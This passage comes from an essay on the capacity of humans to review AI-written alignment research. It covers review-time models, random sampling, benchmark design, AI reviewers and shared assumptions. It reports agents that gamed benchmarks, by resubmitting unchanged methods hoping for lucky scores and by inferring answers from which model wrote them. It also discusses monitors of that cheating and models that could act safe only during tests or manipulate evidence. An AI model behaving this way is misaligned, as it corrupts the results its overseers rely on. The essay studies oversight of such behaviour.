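| 3 hours | 4.9 hours | 126 | 59% | 4.4% |
| 8 hours | 7.4 hours | 65 | 73% | 2.9% |

The longer a paper takes to understand, the longer the reviewer should keep checking it, since she has already spent the time needed to understand it. The papers that Kirgis and colleagues' reviewers graded belong near the bottom of the table. Unclear writing moves other papers towards the bottom too, so an organisation could increase its review capacity by making agents write clearly.

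The best checking time per output does not depend on the number of outputs or reviewers. If output grows tenfold, reviewers should therefore read each chosen paper as carefully as before and leave more papers unread. If they needed an hour to understand each output but tried to check all 1,670, they would have 36 minutes for each. According to the model they would catch nothing, although in practice they would still notice a few obvious mistakes. The danger is greatest when an organisation counts such a brief check as a review, as with the silent approvals that multiplied when the load on code reviewers doubled.

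### Which input matters most

The next table starts from the case where reviewers take one hour to understand each output and catch 6.2% of all errors. It changes one input at a time, with checking time adjusted to its best value for each change.

| Input | Starting value | Share caught if halved | Share caught if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs per week | 1,670 | 12.5% | 3.1% |
| Total reviewer hours per week | 1,000 | 3.1% | 12.5% |
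| Speed of finding errors, *k* | 0.18 per hour | 3.6% | 10.2% |
| Time to understand an output | 1 hour | 7.3% | 5.1% |

The time reviewers spend on each output matters less than might be expected. The best total is about four hours, but reviewers catch 4.9% of the errors at two hours and 5.9% at six. Whether a review should take three hours or five is therefore the least important part of the problem.

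Output matters most because it can change much faster than the reviewers' hours, though doubling those hours has as large an effect as halving the output. Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent's language model use at about $4 an hour, and they paid their human researchers $150 an hour. The ten teams of five agents could have worked for at most 2,400 hours in total, which would cost $9,600 at $4 an hour, not counting the computers that trained the models. A week of work by the 50 reviewers would cost $150,000. If output rose tenfold, the same 50 reviewers would catch 0.6% of the errors, and keeping the share at 6.2% would take 500 reviewers.

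The least certain input is *k*, the speed at which reviewers find errors. All the estimates come from readers of medical papers, and errors in AI-written alignment research may be much harder to spot. If *k* were a tenth as large, reviewers would do best to spend about 11 hours on each output, and they would catch 0.9% of all errors. Measuring *k* for alignment papers would improve this calculation more than refining the formulas would.

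### What the model leaves out

The model treats all errors as equally easy to find, which Cole's experiment contradicts. If half of the errors were easy, with a *k* of 0.4, and half were hard, with a *k* of 0.03, a reviewer would still find 29% of them in 1.9 hours, which fits the *BMJ* figure just as well. But after ten hours she would find 62% instead of 83%, and about three quarters of the hard errors would remain. The model therefore overestimates how much long reviews catch. It also doesn't account for how serious errors are, and the hard ones may well be the serious ones.

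False alarms also take time. In Porter's inspections at Lucent, reviewers raised nearly eight points for every real fault. At that rate, alignment reviewers who caught about 104 errors a week would raise about 800 points. If each took 15 minutes to settle, that would take 200 hours a week, a fifth of the total.

Reviewers are also less interchangeable than the formula implies. Kirgis and colleagues relied on people who had spent months on the same question, and an organisation with 50 reviewers may have only two for a given topic. If most of the week's outputs are on that topic, 40 hours of review are available for them, not 1,000.

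Reviewers could save time because many of the agents' methods are similar. In the August study, 98% of the methods for stopping a model from giving in to users' mistaken beliefs trained it on its own corrected answers, and 95% of those for power seeking used a single family of training techniques. A reviewer who handled only one type of failure would not need to understand each method from scratch. If one hour of background reading served ten methods, reviewers in the starting case would catch 9.0% of all errors instead of 6.2%. But after seeing the same sound design many times, they might miss a flaw in the next version. Chen and colleagues also found that the methods became more complex during a run, so later ones would take longer to follow.

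People may not need to read most of the outputs. The August study reported one winning method for each failure, and one person working 20 hours a week could give each of the ten winners a six-hour review in three weeks. This is the best reason to think the calculation overstates the problem. But choosing winners by score also favours methods with faults that inflate their scores, so winners warrant more suspicion than the average method. The agents also shared results and code through a forum. In a test on a single failure, the best score fell from 23.3% to 17.1% when the researchers removed the forum. The test had only one run with the forum and one without, but it suggests that agents build on each other's work, so a mistake in a method that nobody read could end up in the winner.

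Some problems appear only when a reviewer compares many outputs. A program rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 percentage points. All ten winning methods made the models worse at following instructions, in five cases by 9.5 to 12 points. Each drop was within the margin of error, so each method passed. A reviewer who spent a week on any one method could reasonably have attributed its drop to chance.

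## Sampling, machine checking and AI reviewers

By the calculation above, if 50 reviewers face 1,670 outputs a week and need an hour to understand each one, they catch about 6% of the errors. Instead of trying to read everything, an organisation in that position could check a random sample, score the work with a program, use AI systems as reviewers, or have AI systems condense many results into a few that people read closely.

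### Checking a random sample

Suppose a share *x* of all outputs is seriously flawed, and a reviewer picks *n* outputs at random and recognises every serious flaw. The probability that the reviewer finds none is (1 − *x*)ⁿ. If 1% of outputs are seriously flawed, 300 random checks will find none of them only 4.9% of the time. An organisation that finds no serious flaws in 300 checks can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of its outputs are seriously flawed. This means that if the share were 1% or more, the checks would have found no serious flaws less than one time in twenty.

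Setting (1 − *x*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives the number of checks for any other bound:

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-x)} \approx \frac{3}{x}$$

This approximation, known as the rule of three, works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *x*) is close to −*x* when *x* is small. It does not depend on the total number of outputs, so 300 checks that find no errors give the same assurance about three thousand outputs as about three million.

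Real reviewers miss flaws. If a reviewer recognises a flawed output with probability *p*, each random check turns up a flaw with probability *xp*, and the number of clean checks needed rises to

$$n \approx \frac{3}{xp}$$

At the 29% detection rate of the *BMJ* referees, a 1% bound takes roughly 1,000 outputs instead of 300. (This treats each flawed output as containing one error. An output with several would be easier to recognise as flawed.)

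| Chance of recognising a flawed output | Clean checks for a 5% bound | For a 1% bound | For a 0.1% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 29% | 207 | 1,034 | 10,345 |
| 3% | 2,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

The reviewers have enough time to do this for the middle row. Under the same reading model, reviewers who spend an hour understanding each output and three hours checking it recognise 42% of the flawed ones. They would need to check about 720 outputs, which would take about 2,900 hours, or three weeks' work for all 50 reviewers. It would still take three weeks if output grew tenfold.

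The formula assumes that every check comes up clean. Even if only 0.5% of outputs are flawed, a perfect reviewer will find at least one flaw in 300 checks 78% of the time. One flaw raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, and two raise it to 6.3. In the August study by Chen and colleagues, monitors caught cheating in 2.4% of runs, so 300 random runs would include about seven with cheating, in addition to any honest mistakes. Sampling AI research today is therefore more likely to show a substantial error rate than to confirm a low one. Measuring the rate is still useful, because an organisation could hold back a batch of work when it jumps.

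The sample also has to be random. At Anthropic, software chooses the 50 or so records of agents' work that people see each week, and it doesn't choose them at random. Even if all 50 looked fine, that would not put an upper limit on how many of the others have problems.

The least reliable part of the calculation is *p*, the share of flawed outputs that reviewers recognise. Planting errors measures *p* only for the kind of error planted, but Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute expect errors in AI research to be concentrated where reviewers are weakest. Reviewers will flag 0.29% of what they read if 1% of outputs are flawed and they recognise 29% of those, but also if 10% are flawed and they recognise 2.9%. The sample can't distinguish these two cases, and no sample, however large, will reveal errors that reviewers can't see at all.

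### When one error decides the outcome

A 1% bound still allows up to 16 flawed outputs among 1,670, and 167 among 16,700. An organisation can accept this if the outputs are routine code changes that developers can undo. The bound is much less reassuring if a decision to release a new model depends on two or three results, because it applies to the whole collection and provides very little information about any particular result.

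If one decisive result among 1,670 outputs is wrong, a random sample of 300 has an 18% chance of including it. A reviewer who recognises 29% of flawed outputs therefore has about a 5% chance overall of catching the error. With 16,700 outputs and the same sample size, that chance falls to about 0.5%.

Choosing decisive results by their scores also favours inflated ones, although this problem was not apparent in the August study. Of the 39 runs with detected cheating, 26 had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping random variation would raise its score, and only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard. But honest errors that inflate a score leave no such trace in the records.

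Reviewers can read everything the decision depends on and sample the rest, but someone must first identify which results matter to the decision. Bowkis and colleagues point out that if an agent picks the key papers, people avoid judging many results only by trusting the agent's judgement of what matters.

### Work that a program can score

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), sorts research by how people evaluate it. In some fields they mainly check whether a number went up. In what he calls normal science, such as biology or physics, they ask whether an experiment was well designed and whether the explanation fits the data, and further experiments or mathematics help settle the answer. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people can only think about a claim and argue, and they have a much weaker record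 of reaching agreement.

Alignment research includes all three, so a program can take over the checking for some questions and not for others.

| Question | Can a program score the answer? | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Does a training method make a model give in less often to users' mistaken beliefs? | Yes, with benchmarks | Whether the benchmarks resemble real use |
| How much of a strong model's ability can a weak teacher bring out? | Yes, on a scale from 0 to 1 | Whether the result carries over to people supervising AI |
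| Does an algorithm have a mathematically defined property? | Yes, if there is a formal proof | Whether the definition captures what people care about |
| Has a method fixed a failure that appears only in tasks lasting days? | Partly, but each test is long and needs many repetitions | Whether a shorter test is a fair substitute |
| Does a model have a failure that nobody has seen before? | No, because no test exists | Nearly everything |
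| Do all the results together show that the next model is safe? | No | Nearly everything |

Formal proof probably covers less of alignment research than its success in mathematics suggests. Carlsmith sees formal methods as less central than experiments, and he counts attempts to formalise agency as conceptual research. A proof assistant can confirm what follows from a definition of agency, but people have to decide whether the definition is a good one.

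Benchmarks cover more, and their designers have learned to make them harder to cheat. Chen and colleagues scored each method on three to five safety benchmarks and combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and then takes a root. A method that closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third therefore scores zero, where an ordinary average would give it 40%. They also kept one benchmark hidden from the agents. When they let agents optimise against a single benchmark, the gains did not generalise.

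Building such tests takes skill, as Wen, Qiu and colleagues show in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), their technical account of Anthropic's April experiment. For the coding task, they balanced right and wrong answers at every level of difficulty and drew the answers from many different models, so that style would not reveal which answers were right. An agent still learned to group the answers by the model that wrote them and work out which groups were usually right. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as strict as about ten in hundreds of hours. Wen and colleagues ended up using only the chat task for the search, because agents found too many ways around the mathematics and coding tasks.

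They conclude that automated research is already practical on what they call *outcome-gradable* problems, and that the bottleneck is moving to test design. This saves effort but concentrates the risk, because a flaw in a test affects everything that agents optimise against it. Bowkis and colleagues expect this to get worse when agents start to write the tests as well.

### AI reviewers and the errors they find

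For questions that no benchmark can settle, an organisation could have AI systems read the work. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) measured how well they do this by the same method as the medical journals, planting errors in papers and counting how many the reviewers reported. It compared two purpose-built systems with a plain model that was only told to review the paper. One of the purpose-built systems, OpenAIReview, keeps a running summary as it works through the text.

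When the planted errors were small changes to the mathematics, the plain model found 45.8% of them and OpenAIReview found 47.3%. OpenAIReview did better than the plain model by 10 to 18 percentage points on errors in claims, reasoning and experiments, where a reviewer has to connect separate parts of the paper. The other system, coarse, found 19.6% of the errors in claims and 26.3% of those in experiments. These rates are not far from the 25% to 33% of major errors that medical referees found, although the papers and errors were very different. Both purpose-built systems gave only their five to ten most important comments per paper, so they may have detected errors they did not report.

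Tests with planted errors can overstate how well software finds errors if the planting leaves traces. *FLAWS* (2025) used language models to insert errors that undermine a paper's main claim, similar to the decisive errors that sampling tends to miss. It lists avoiding traces of the insertion as one of the main difficulties in building its 713 test cases.

False alarms are harder to count because somebody has to decide which reports are false. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) counts a report as false if it doesn't match a known error in the paper. Its case studies found that the list of known errors was highly unlikely to be missing genuine ones. For *To Err Is Human* (2025), people instead judged each of the 316 possible mistakes that an AI checker had flagged in 60 published AI papers. A checker that is allowed to report more problems is also more likely to name the real error, so *Reviewing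 Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) gives each hit rate with the number of problems the checker could name.

Even correct reports take time to check. The 60 papers had an average of 5.3 flags each. At that rate, 1,670 outputs a week would produce about 8,800 flags. Checking them at 15 minutes each would take people 2,200 hours, more than twice the time the 50 reviewers have. The real number might be lower, because the researchers chose only papers in which the checker had flagged something potentially substantive. But an AI reviewer saves human time only if people trust it enough to leave many of its reports, or many of the papers it passes, unread.

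### How much people rely on the AI reviewer

Suppose an AI reviewer catches 47% of the errors in a paper and a human reviewer catches 29%. If they miss errors independently, together they catch 62% (1 − 0.53 × 0.71), and a 1% bound from a random sample would take about 480 clean checks instead of the 1,034 needed with the human reviewer alone. The pair catch only 47% if the human reviewer approves the paper without reading it because the AI report is clean, or if she reads carefully but finds only errors the AI system had already found.

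The benefit of adding an AI reviewer depends on how the human reviewer responds to its verdict, which benchmarks of the software alone cannot measure. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's verdict too readily. Bowkis and colleagues argue that pressure to get through large volumes will make reviewers less likely to catch mistakes, citing a 2012 review of automation bias by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt.

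The evidence of over-reliance on AI in research and code review is suggestive at best. Developers reported worries in Newman's survey, and a reproduction study by Brodeur and colleagues found that human-only teams caught more coding errors than teams using AI tools. Over-reliance would explain that result, but so would time lost to managing the tools. A better test would give some reviewers an AI report that omits a known error, and compare how often they find it with how often reviewers without a report do.

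An AI reviewer may also make some of the same errors as the AI researcher. In the August study, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the methods, approved the code and confirmed suspected cheating afterwards. This worked well enough against the cheating it found, partly because the monitor could read the agents' reasoning and some agents stated their plans openly. One described rerunning an unchanged model as "just a lottery". Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents were not trying hard to evade detection. Honest misunderstandings are more worrying, because a model that misreads an idea when writing a method may misread it the same way when checking one.

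### Ten results that share an assumption

The proposals so far address only errors within individual outputs. Bowkis and colleagues warn that ten correct papers can still mislead if they share an unproven assumption. A small calculation shows that this effect can be large.

Suppose that before seeing any evidence, a reviewer thinks a new model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Ten papers then test the model, and all ten report reassuring results. Each paper had a 90% chance of doing so if the model is safe and a 30% chance if it is not. If the papers are independent, each one triples the odds that the model is safe, and together they raise the odds to about 59,000 to 1.

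Now suppose all ten papers assume the model cannot tell a test from real use, and there is a 10% chance that this assumption is wrong. If it is wrong, an unsafe model would behave well during the tests and pass them as often as a safe one. Allowing for that chance, the probability that the model is unsafe is about 9%. A hundred more papers with the same assumption would not lower it.

To see the problem, a reviewer has to notice the assumption and estimate how likely it is to fail. She might manage this with ten papers. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems to make it harder by basing safety assessments on much more evidence. They also expect agents with the same training to share assumptions that nobody has written down.

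### Condensing many results into a few

Bowkis and colleagues suggest future research on *compactification*, which addresses both the volume and the shared assumptions. An agent would periodically study a large body of research and produce a small number of completely new outputs that capture what it has learned. A separate agent would then read only the new outputs and try to predict the conclusions of the original research. The compactification would be scored by how accurate those predictions are, and developers could train agents to improve that score.

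If ten outputs replaced the week's 1,670, the 50 reviewers could spend a total of 100 hours on each. With far fewer results to combine, people would also have a better chance of finding which ones rely on the same assumption.

The score measures whether the new outputs are faithful to the old ones, not whether they are right. If the original papers share a false assumption, a perfect compactification will reproduce it. An average score would also reward leaving out exceptions. If 99 experiments find that a method works and one finds that it fails when the model recognises a test, a summary that omits the failure can still predict 99% of the conclusions. A scoring rule could give extra weight to results that contradict the rest, but somebody would have to decide which contradictions matter. The agent that makes the predictions might also know the field well enough to guess the conclusions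 without the summary, which would make a poor summary look good.

These problems seem easier to solve than the one the proposal addresses. Researchers could plant a decisive negative result in a collection of papers and see whether it survives.

### Judging the process that produced the work

Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process behind it. To judge whether a string theory textbook is accurate, someone can try to follow the physics, or can look at the authors' reputations and the peer review it went through. Most real judgements mix the two. A detective believes a detailed, consistent alibi partly because few people could invent one, and would have less reason to believe the same story from a superintelligence. Similarly, code review that catches innocent mistakes may be good enough if the manager has separate reasons to think no employee is hiding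 bugs.

People mostly trust human research on this basis, as do the mathematicians who check established authors less strictly. For AI systems, Carlsmith suggests studying how their behaviour carries over from work that people can check to work that they can't. If people can evaluate physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not 3, they can train a system on level 1 and test it on level 2, which gives some evidence about how it will do on level 3. Tools that reveal what a model is trying to do would also help.

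Carlsmith acknowledges that the extrapolation fails if the system is deliberately manipulating the evidence. Bowkis and colleagues see a difficulty even with an honest system, because nobody can confirm that good performance has carried over to a task whose results nobody can judge. Carlsmith's method is more persuasive when level 3 is a harder version of level 2 than when it requires a different kind of judgement, and combining evidence about safety may differ in kind from running an experiment.

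Carlsmith also lists ways AI systems can amplify human evaluation of outputs. They can break a judgement into smaller ones, argue opposite sides in front of a human judge, or learn to imitate careful human evaluations and apply them at scale. He doubts that these methods can extend evaluation without limit. A large team of typical online workers would probably fail to evaluate new string theory, however cleverly the task was divided. But he thinks the easier goal of evaluating research as well as the best human experts may be within reach. Bowkis and colleagues reply that some of the smaller judgements will still be hard, and that existing methods don't explain how to recombine answers that depend on one another.

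Both sides propose similar experiments. Carlsmith would plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who can't spot them unaided, and test whether AI assistance helps. Bowkis and colleagues would use tasks that specialists can judge and non-specialists can't, with the specialists supplying the right answers. These experiments would measure *p* for the kind of error that the rule of three does not cover.

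### The laboratories' case for optimism

Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, has made the optimistic case for several years. In 2023 he told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that "evaluation is easier than generation" for many tasks, including alignment research. If so, people can supervise more research than they could produce themselves.

Leike's 2026 essay *Alignment is not solved* argues that people need only build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it well. That model can then work on the harder problem of aligning a superintelligence. Leike expects people to be able to check the model's work, because they can read and understand human-level research in their own field. Several areas already have measures of progress, including training strong models with weak ones and automated audits, in which one AI system tries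 to provoke another into misbehaving. Where models can't tell which ideas are promising, they can try many, filter the findings and replicate the most interesting ones repeatedly.

Leike reports that models improved a great deal on the automated audits over six months of 2025, and that simple changes to training had large effects. He also says that the audits are a very imperfect measure, and that Anthropic's research on overseeing hard, fuzzy tasks made little progress despite a good part of a year's effort. In its account of the April experiment, Anthropic suggests that progress on checkable problems could help with uncheckable ones. If agents find much better ways for weak models to supervise strong ones, it says, developers could use those methods to train agents to evaluate fuzzier research.

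A specialist can probably judge a single paper more easily than she could write it. But when AI systems write the papers and people evaluate them, evaluation can be slower than writing even if it is easier. In one case, AI agents spent less than half of a $3,000 budget on a paper that took an expert days to review. Replication is also limited, because repeating an experiment exposes a lucky result but not a mistaken interpretation that every repetition shares.

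A commenter on Leike's essay objects that people can't check an agent's judgement as a separate step. An agent that writes a program makes dozens of small choices about what to plot and which patterns to mention, so checking its judgement would mean checking everything. This is a fair objection to filtering findings at the end, but a weaker one to benchmarks with hidden test data, which can expose a bad choice even if nobody knows where the agent made it.

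Even if Leike is right about the models, the people and organisations around them may not be ready. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at ICML 2026, criticises the assumption that alignment research will speed up automatically as AI systems become more capable. Some researchers and forecasters have used that assumption to predict a critical 6 to 12 months in which most alignment work will happen. The paper argues that the main obstacles are structural and that progress depends on building institutional capacity.

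Review capacity is one thing institutions would have to build in advance. In 6 to 12 months, the 50 reviewers could read 6,500 to 13,000 outputs at four hours each. Agents in the August study produced about 1,600 in 48-hour runs. An organisation could run many more agents within a day of deciding to, but before the period began it would need to have found and trained the extra reviewers, written the tests and measured how many errors both miss.
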